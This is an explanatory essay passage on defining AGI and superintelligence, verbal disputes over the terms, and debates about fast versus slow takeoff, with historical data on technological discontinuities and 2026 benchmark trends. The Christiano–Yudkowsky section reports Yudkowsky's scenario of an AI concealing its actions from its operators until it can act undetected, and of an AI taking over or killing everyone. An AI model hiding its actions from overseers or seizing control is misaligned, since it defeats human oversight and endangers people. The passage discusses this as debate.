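- Some definitions refer to effects on the world, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. No laboratory can test for this, because the result depends partly on what people allow AI to do. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if nobody lets it run experiments on patients.
- Others refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect. These are hard to observe, and developers keep building systems that pass the proposed tests without having the expected inner workings.
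- The most common definitions refer to behaviour in tests. They encourage developers to build systems that score well but may not be useful.

People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by a system's properties, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those properties are only weakly linked to the effects. They imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI had just released. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

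Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve given tasks, from power, the ability to change the environment. A system's power depends on the access people give it, so a superintelligence kept in a guarded building would have enormous capability and almost no power. They infer that people can stay in control at any level of capability, partly because businesses have strong incentives not to deploy AI without oversight. The argument from incentives is the weakest part of their case, since a business may also have strong incentives to give its system more access than competitors give theirs.

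Narayanan and Kapoor write that we might have "AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, or vice versa". The first two imagined cases fit this description. They doubt that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and that some sudden effects might then follow. They therefore recommend early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. Accepting this possibility is in tension with the essay's subtitle, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They make a good case that AGI is not the threshold to watch, but a weaker case that no threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

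Some people who expect a great change also separate the terms. Hassabis said in 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He thought AGI was possible within five years, so in his usage the approach to the singularity began before AGI existed.

### Does any disagreement remain without the word?

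If people use one name for several thresholds, some of their arguments may be about the name alone. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal disputes*, offers a way to check, starting with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Separating the two meanings ends the argument, as it did when Nora and Tom disagreed about the machine M.

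In Chalmers's method of elimination, the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if settling it either way would also settle the original question. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about facts; otherwise it is probably only about the word. The method can fail for words so basic that no others can replace them. Chalmers suggests that "good" might be such a word in a language with no other moral terms. "AGI" is not, since people routinely define it in other words.

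Yudkowsky recommends a similar exercise on the website Read the Sequences, but to expose hidden disagreements rather than dissolve apparent ones. He suggests that people who all say they expect "artificial intelligence" might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe them without the term.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers a public argument in late 2025 between two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Hassabis, over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was about to leave his research post at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. He argued that human intelligence only seems general to us, and that we are terrible at chess compared with computers. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that the human brain could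 in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Chalmers suggests handling disputes about what something is by replacing the disputed word with numbered versions of it. For "general", *general-1* could mean "able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data", and *general-2* could mean "able to do most possible tasks well with the limited time and memory it has".

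Hassabis and LeCun agree that human intelligence is not completely general. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, and that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, may not play optimally.

They do seem to disagree about whether people are general-1. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, calls it "far from an obvious fact" that brains have this property even approximately. It adds that the question misses the point, because real people with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. LeCun could therefore concede that people are general-1 and still deny that human intelligence is general. By Chalmers's guide, the disagreement about general-1 isn't part of the original dispute, so the argument over whether people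 have general intelligence is almost entirely verbal.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree on related questions, but on fewer than their tone suggests. Like Hassabis, LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a quotation in the forum thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. He thinks that language models won't reach that point. Hassabis partly agrees. According to Fortune, he told audiences at Davos in January 2026 that models built exactly like today's would not be enough and that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs.

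They differ more about timing. LeCun calls predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50 percent, and his colleague Shane Legg has said a minimal form could arrive as early as 2028. They could debate timing without using the disputed term "AGI" by asking, for example, when a program will be able to do most of an office worker's job.

Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about semantics. They reply that words matter a great deal when they define a whole field's goal, since researchers who think of people as general may aim only to imitate them and so neglect useful tasks that people can't do. This is a reasonable point about what to build, but it doesn't make whether human intelligence is "general" a factual question. Chalmers accepts that verbal disputes can have serious consequences, especially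 in laws and contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't simply drop the term "AGI" while Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it.

People who disagree about whether there is one threshold or several would still disagree about the future if they stopped using all four names. They could be asked how long it would take to get from the first machine that does most desk work as well as a typical person to the first that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts in almost every field. Some would say months, others would say decades, and some would say it may never happen.

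### Replacement terms

Some writers have replaced AGI with terms that specify which change they mean. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed *transformative AI*, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effects rather than on a comparison with human minds. Thousands of specialist programs would count if their effects were large enough, while a superintelligence confined to a guarded building, without such effects, would not. However, nobody can confirm that a system is transformative until the transition is under way.

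In 2021 Karnofsky proposed a narrower term, *PASTA* (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Because the term names a capability, observers could look for it before the transformation it might cause. An AI could qualify without being able to look after children or sell houses. Automating AI research alone would not be enough, although a system that did so might help to build PASTA. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even PASTA would speed up scientific progress, because they don't think science is held back by a lack of new findings.

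Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term *powerful AI* instead of "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. This description specifies intelligence, computer access, independence, number of copies and speed separately, whereas "AGI" often leaves most of them unspecified.

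Narayanan and Kapoor object that Amodei mixes capability with power. A system needs only capability to prove a theorem, but it also needs people's permission to order materials or direct experiments. The mixture is useful to forecasters, who need both to predict what AI will do to the world, but anyone checking whether powerful AI has arrived should record the two separately.

LeCun has suggested alternatives too. At Meta he preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, which he pronounced like the French word for "friend", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and also do useful things that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks instead of using an endless list of benchmarks. But "important" is no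 more precise than "economically valuable", so people could argue about this term much as they do about AGI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses a ladder of milestones instead of one threshold:

| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Gap since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The programming work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | – |
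| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, also faster and in many copies | August 2027 | 5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 3 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 1 month |

AGI is not one of the milestones. In the story, a company announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, but the forecast doesn't depend on whether the announcement is true. The early milestones concern only AI research, so a system could reach them while still being unable to do most jobs. Having separate milestones also makes the forecast easier to check. If a superhuman coder appeared and no superhuman AI researcher followed for five years, readers would know which step of the forecast was wrong.

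The gaps are short because each system speeds up the research that leads to the next. The accompanying forecast puts the time from the first milestone to the last at about a year, with wide error margins. It estimates that human researchers without AI help would need years for the first step and decades for the later ones. The four milestones could therefore look like one event or several events generations apart, depending on how much AI speeds up research.

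### Who benefits from a vague term?

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the people and organisations trying to build it. They say that companies use the term to attract investment and avoid accountability, and that politicians use it to avoid harder work on social problems. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears a promise or threat about AGI to ask which problems the speaker wants to cover up.

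"Superintelligence" can serve a similar purpose. When Meta put the word in the name of its new AI team, Semafor called the label "really just marketing".

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He notes that "AI" gave way to "AGI" in public debate as if this were a natural development, and that superintelligence then appeared as the next step. People who accept this progression stop asking whether anyone should build these systems. He adds that forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since at least the mid-twentieth century. In his view, such a date is close enough to justify huge investments but distant enough to postpone accountability.

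This description fits many early forecasts, including Good's. It fits the recent surveys less well, because the expected date has not stayed the same distance away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

O'Sullivan also merges the terms himself, which shows how easily it happens. He writes that, according to Ulam, von Neumann spoke of machines that would improve their own design until they reached superhuman ability. Ulam's account of that conversation mentions no such machines. The idea comes from Good, and attributing it to von Neumann makes the ladder look older and more unified than it is.

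*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) focuses more on the effects of believing in AGI than on the term's vagueness. Companies and governments that expect AGI have a strong reason to build it first, and their competition makes it more likely to arrive. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI ever does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is a good argument against treating AGI as fate, but it doesn't show that the change is imaginary, because the belief could help bring AGI about.

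The companies' interests don't settle the question either, because a firm can benefit from a prediction that is correct. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that policy discussions often treat AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at large technology companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". Their sincerity doesn't make them right, but it counts against the idea that the term is only advertising.

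A vague word can also refer to something real. The Industrial Revolution happened, though historians disagree about the decade in which it began. Fisher and Severini themselves write about AGI without an especially precise definition, and readers can follow them. The claim that machines will one day surpass people at nearly all intellectual work is clear enough, even if nobody could name the exact year it became true.

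This defence works for a vague word but not for one with several meanings, and "AGI" has both problems. A prediction that "AGI will arrive by 2030" could be right if "AGI" means a system that matches a typical person at most cognitive tasks, but decades too early if it means one that matches an expert at all of them.

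## Should we expect one moment or a gradual change?

People who agree on a threshold can still disagree about how machines will cross it. Some expect a single day that divides history in two, while others expect something like the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could have dated while living through it. They usually argue about whether the change will be "sudden", but a change can be sudden in any one of three senses without being sudden in the other two. The word can mean that progress jumps above its earlier trend, that the whole change takes little time, or that nobody can predict what comes next.

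### Jumps, speed and unpredictability

Researchers call a jump well above the earlier trend a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. For example, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. But it didn't begin a period of rapid change. On many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

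A change can also be fast without any jump. If the number of AI researchers a company can run doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year while staying on trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of growth "continuous, but fast". Its example is world output over the last 10,000 years, which roughly fits one hyperbolic curve, although the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

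Unpredictability is separate from both. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The jump was enormous, but Grace thinks someone watching the trends could have predicted it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a ballistic missile can't cross an ocean unless it flies extremely fast.

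The printing press is closer to a case of gradual change. After its invention, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Grace found that the jump at that point was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and the change took generations. Even so, a printer in 1500 could hardly have foreseen how cheap books would affect religion and science.

In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from an explosive aftermath. AGI could develop gradually from ordinary products and then set off an intelligence explosion, or it could arrive through a surprise discovery and change little for years. The returns to AI research matter mainly for the aftermath.

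A transition with many steps can still be short. In the *AI 2027* scenario, only nine months separate the first of the four milestones from the last, so someone who took a year's leave would miss the whole series. (AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* is much less certain than the story, with a range for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100.)

### Could one system pull ahead?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. The posts mainly concern whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a process they called "foom".

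Yudkowsky thought that an intelligence explosion might enable a single AI to take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In his view, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps others make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Econlib summarises this process as gradual and decentralised, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moves first.

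The debate combines two separate disagreements, one about how long the change will take and another about how far ahead one project can get. In the next phase of Hanson's economic model, for example, the world economy may double within days, but he expected many firms and machines to produce that growth together.

Whether one system can pull ahead depends on how quickly others can copy it. Suppose every leading AI doubles its efficiency once a year, and competitors need three months to copy the leader's latest improvements. The leader is then about 1.2 times as efficient as the others. If efficiency doubles every week but copying still takes three months, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as efficient.

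So fast progress makes Yudkowsky's scenario more likely, unless copying speeds up too. It might, because AI systems could help competitors reproduce a discovery, and spies can steal a finished program. Hanson's scenario depends on improvements continuing to spread even when the leader has a strong reason to keep them secret. Today's companies often reach similar results within months of each other, which supports Hanson's scenario. But while a lead of a few months matters little when progress takes years, it would matter more if progress sped up.

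### How long is a slow takeoff?

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's 2014 book divided takeoffs into fast ones lasting minutes to days, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. These labels describe only speed, so a fast takeoff might follow a smooth curve, and a slow one might consist of three large jumps with decades of stagnation between them.

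The length also depends on when the clock starts, since AGI in a looser sense can arrive years before AGI in a stricter one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoids this problem by using economic statistics. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. World output took nineteen years to double from its 2000 level, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever had. He expects years to pass between AI that produces 50 percent annual growth and AI that produces 100 percent, which would make his slow takeoff moderate in Bostrom's terms.

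*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows how misleading the word "slow" can be. In its example, AI can fully replace human workers, and AI's output triples every year. The table below also assumes that human output grows 3 percent a year and that AI starts out producing 1 percent as much as people do.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
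| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 5% |
| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 9% |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 18% |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | 42% |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | 85% |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | 136% |

The first one-year doubling starts a few months into year 4. Total output has already more than doubled over the preceding four years, so this takeoff counts as slow. AI's growth rate stays constant, and the table has no sudden jump. But for the first two years an economist could mistake AI's contribution for a good business cycle, and four years later AI produces more than 80 percent of total output.

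### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano argues for a slow takeoff. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is almost as good. That AI would transform the world almost as much. The most powerful systems would therefore appear in a world that weaker ones had already changed, and people would have had some warning.

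In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky rejected the second step of this essay's argument. He agreed that a slightly worse AI will exist first, though perhaps by only a few hours. But he denied that 95 percent of the technology gives 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not simply fly 80 percent slower. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

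He also thinks that an AI's situation can change abruptly while its abilities improve smoothly. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to wait, because its operators would probably catch it. An AI that was certain it could hide everything could act. The difference in ability might be small, but people would see nothing unusual from the weaker system and possibly a catastrophe from the stronger one.

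Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzee brains are similar to human ones, but chimpanzees have done nothing that resembles a tenth of building a nuclear power station. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for usefulness, so we shouldn't expect chimpanzees to be useful. AI developers do select for it, so progress in usefulness should be smoother. Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select for engineering ability either. It selected people for tasks like making hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be able to build power stations. He thinks this shows that a fairly small change to a mind can greatly widen what it can do.

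Yudkowsky is right that such a step was possible for brains, but we can't infer from this how large the corresponding step would be for AI, or whether developers would take it all at once. Frontier models have so far gained abilities unevenly, and companies have sold many intermediate versions. This is closer to what Christiano describes, although it doesn't rule out a more abrupt step later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about self-improvement. Christiano says that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky again compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. He writes that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a reactor in which each neutron triggers 0.999 further neutrons on average and one in which it triggers 1.001.

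A reactor just below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction and one just above it take many generations of neutrons to diverge. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, a reactor where each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 in the next generation has about 905 after a hundred generations, and one where the average is 1.001 has about 1,105. After ten thousand generations, the first has none left and the second has nearly 22 million. The change looks instantaneous because those generations pass in moments. If each generation of AI took a month to train and test, crossing the threshold by the same small margin would make little visible difference for years. The comparison therefore supports a sudden change only if the generations are very short or AI passes the threshold by a wide margin.

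Yudkowsky also doubts that economic output would give any warning. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year, never reaching the very high rates that Christiano describes, until an AI killed everyone within seconds. One reason is that laws and institutions keep new technology out of the economy. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time. A better AI could cut the design time to an hour without getting the vaccine to patients much sooner.

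This makes Christiano's definition a one-sided test. If world output doubles in four years, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about the economy. Continued ordinary growth would fit both his prediction and the view that powerful AI is still decades away. World growth has so far come nowhere near the 19 percent a year needed for a four-year doubling, so the statistics can't yet distinguish between the two.

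### How often has technology jumped?

Both sides appeal to history, which AI Impacts has examined in more detail than anyone else in the debate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to chess programs. The team collected suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly, chose measures with usable data, and worked out how fast each measure had been improving before every new record.

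AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to calculate the size of a discontinuity. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, and called a jump robust if the earlier trend was also clear enough to make the new record surprising.

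They found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the 38 trends, which came from 63 events. Ten of these events caused a robust jump of more than a century:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
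| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
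| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |

On average, each trend had a robust jump of this size about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a given measure would have about a 2 percent chance of one over the next twenty years. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Several famous inventions caused no large jump on the measures researchers checked. Syphilis deaths in the United States fell steadily, with no sudden drop when penicillin arrived. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Grace acknowledges that two AI trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth. AlphaGo might have been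 a counterexample, but in a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was overestimating how large a jump it was.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady improvement can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a good ocean liner, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. Planes kept getting faster, and by 1919 one could fly the whole distance at about four times the speed of the best liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic therefore roughly quadrupled at once, after sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes. AI might behave similarly wherever a job requires a minimum level of reliability. An AI accountant could improve for years without appearing in any statistics because it made too many mistakes for anyone to trust, and then become good enough for thousands of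 firms at about the same time.

A jump can also be a sign of fast progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace says this was a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, it is more important to know whether progress returns to its old rate after a jump.

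The results also depend heavily on what the researchers measured and how they extended the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which also fits the data. Nuclear weapons were a very large jump in energy per kilogram, but not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar, because they were so expensive.

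AI Impacts found no persuasive argument for expecting AI to jump more than other technologies, though it considers the question open. Its study is good evidence that jumps of a century's progress are rare, but it provides much less evidence about smaller jumps. In a field where one year of progress matters a great deal, a jump of two or three years could surprise everyone.

### A smooth curve, or slow adoption?

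In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) argues that people will experience the transition as gradual. He opens by claiming that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", then notes how normal life still is. He says people get used to each new ability and begin to expect the next, so they go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a novel. He describes exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back.

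This is correct about exponentials, but a smooth change could still be fast enough to overwhelm people. Altman himself imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. He suggests that people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next.

He also uses "event horizon" loosely. The phrase is supposed to mark the point beyond which forecasts fail, but his essay makes several forecasts for the years after it, including systems with original insights in 2026, robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and people who still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. His claim makes more sense if he means that the process is already under way and will be hard to stop.

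*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* points out that Altman is not a disinterested observer. As the head of a company building superintelligence, he benefits if the public expects it to be exciting and manageable. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it clearly won't be. Altman does say that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI to reliably act on what people really want. The gentle transition he describes therefore depends on solving a very hard problem in time, and smooth progress does not guarantee that this will happen.

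Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. They think AI is a normal technology and that the speed of adoption limits its effects. Businesses have to find uses for a new system, test it, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they say it is uncertain whether AI will transform the economy even in the long term.

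The steamship *Great Eastern* supports the case for gradual change. Its owners built it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. It apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before new owners used it to lay telegraph cables. A huge jump in what engineers could build had little effect on how people travelled. Similarly, if an AI suddenly became able to teach as well as the best teacher, schools wouldn't empty the following week.

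Yudkowsky also expects institutions to keep powerful technology out of daily life for a long time. But while Narayanan and Kapoor think people will continue to decide what AI may do, so that slow adoption leads to gradual change, he expects the obstacles to last only until an AI can get around them. If he is right, slow adoption makes the eventual change more abrupt, because society would have less experience with powerful AI when that change came.

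Adoption is also much easier in some places than in others. A hospital needs approval before it lets an AI prescribe drugs, but an AI company can use its newest model for research the day training finishes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for medicine, education and law, and weakest for AI research. AI could start improving much faster inside a few companies while most workplaces changed slowly. The series of changes that Genewein and colleagues suggest seems to fit that situation better than a single moment or one smooth transition.

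### The same six months on two measures

In 2026, one respected measure of AI progress showed a leap, while another showed steady improvement. The leap was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

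The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (Astra). *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, it would rise by only seven or eight points between March and September 2026.

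The contrast comes partly from how percentage scores work. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 percent on a benchmark and its odds of success triple every month. Its scores over the next six months would be roughly 1.5, 4, 12, 29, 55 and 79 percent. Most of the increase comes in the last three months, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Nobody would have noticed the rise from almost exactly zero to 0.5 percent in the six months before the benchmark existed.

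The actual ARC-AGI-3 scores are close to this pattern. To see whether Astra was above trend, we can extend the progress from March to July by another six weeks in different ways:

| If each month brings the same | Expected score on 3 September | Astra's 62.7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in percentage points | About 40 percent | Well above trend |
| Percentage growth in the score | About 120 percent | Well below trend |
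| Percentage growth in the odds of success | About 66 percent | Close to trend |

The second row gives an impossible score, so it is unsuitable for forecasting. Odds are a more sensible scale for a measure that must lie between 0 and 100. But three scores from different companies' models can't show that progress follows the odds, and developers may have worked harder on this kind of puzzle once the benchmark appeared.

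A model's score also depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference appeared on a single day, without any change in the model.

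Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, which smooths out leaps because models are usually improving quickly on some tests when they have already saturated others. The scale has no natural unit, so a fifteen-point gain may represent a larger advance at one level than at another. Epoch AI found that the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which was a change in the rate of growth, not a jump.

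The index is the better guide to how quickly frontier models improve in general. ARC-AGI-3 is the better guide for someone who needs a machine that can work out unfamiliar rules, because it shows that the best model went from failing almost completely to doing fairly well within six months. For a business that depended on that one ability, the change would be sudden in practice, just as planes suddenly became useful for crossing the Atlantic.

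Neither measure shows a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump equal to at least ten years of progress on the previous trend. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was only about three months early, even against the straight-line trend in the first row of the table. On Epoch's index, a ten-year jump would now be 150 points at once, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra was about 41 points. AI could therefore go from its present abilities to far beyond human level within a few years without a discontinuity by this standard.

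## Will humans merge with machines instead of being overtaken?

Machines can overtake people only if people stay roughly as they are. Some authors instead expect humans to merge with machines, an idea known as bio-digital fusion. If they are right, the minds that surpass today's humans will be partly human.

At least four different things go by this name:

- A surgeon implants a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer.
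- People leave so much of their remembering and reasoning to AI that it becomes part of how they think, though nothing enters their heads.
- Humans and machines come to depend on each other so completely that evolution acts on them as one unit.
- A computer runs a copy of a person's brain, which people call uploading.

Progress on one kind of merging with machines is weak evidence of progress on the others. A man with paralysis can move a cursor with an implant even if he has never used a chatbot. An office worker may rely on chatbots so much that she struggles to write an email without one, yet have no implant.

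### Vinge's amplified humans and Kurzweil's cloud

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for raising human ability with technology rather than building a separate machine mind. It seemed easier to him than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. In his view, every improvement in people's access to information adds a little to their intelligence. In 1993, he thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

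Most of the projects Vinge proposed need no surgery. They include tools for artists, networks that help teams work better than their members could alone, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. He was more cautious about direct links to the brain. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new pathway alongside the existing ones would be even harder, so he suggested experiments in which an animal's brain would grow around the interface, starting in the embryo.

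Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that it hadn't. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person.

The merger Kurzweil predicts depends on a direct link between the brain and computers. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he describes the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. The lowest ones detect features such as the crossbar of a letter A, and the highest recognise abstractions such as irony. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the top of this hierarchy to artificial levels in the cloud during the 2030s. The cloud can keep growing beyond what would fit in a skull,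 and he expects the combination to have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil's dates look optimistic. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, uses 1,024 electrodes, and the neocortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. Linking to one neuron in a thousand would take about 16,000 times as many electrodes, or fourteen doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until 2040. But in 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years, and at that pace fourteen doublings would take almost a century. Kurzweil is counting on robots inside the brain instead, which could break the trend, but nobody has yet put one in a human brain.

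### Is a chatbot part of its user's mind?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. It qualifies because he always has it with him, consults it easily, and trusts its contents without checking.

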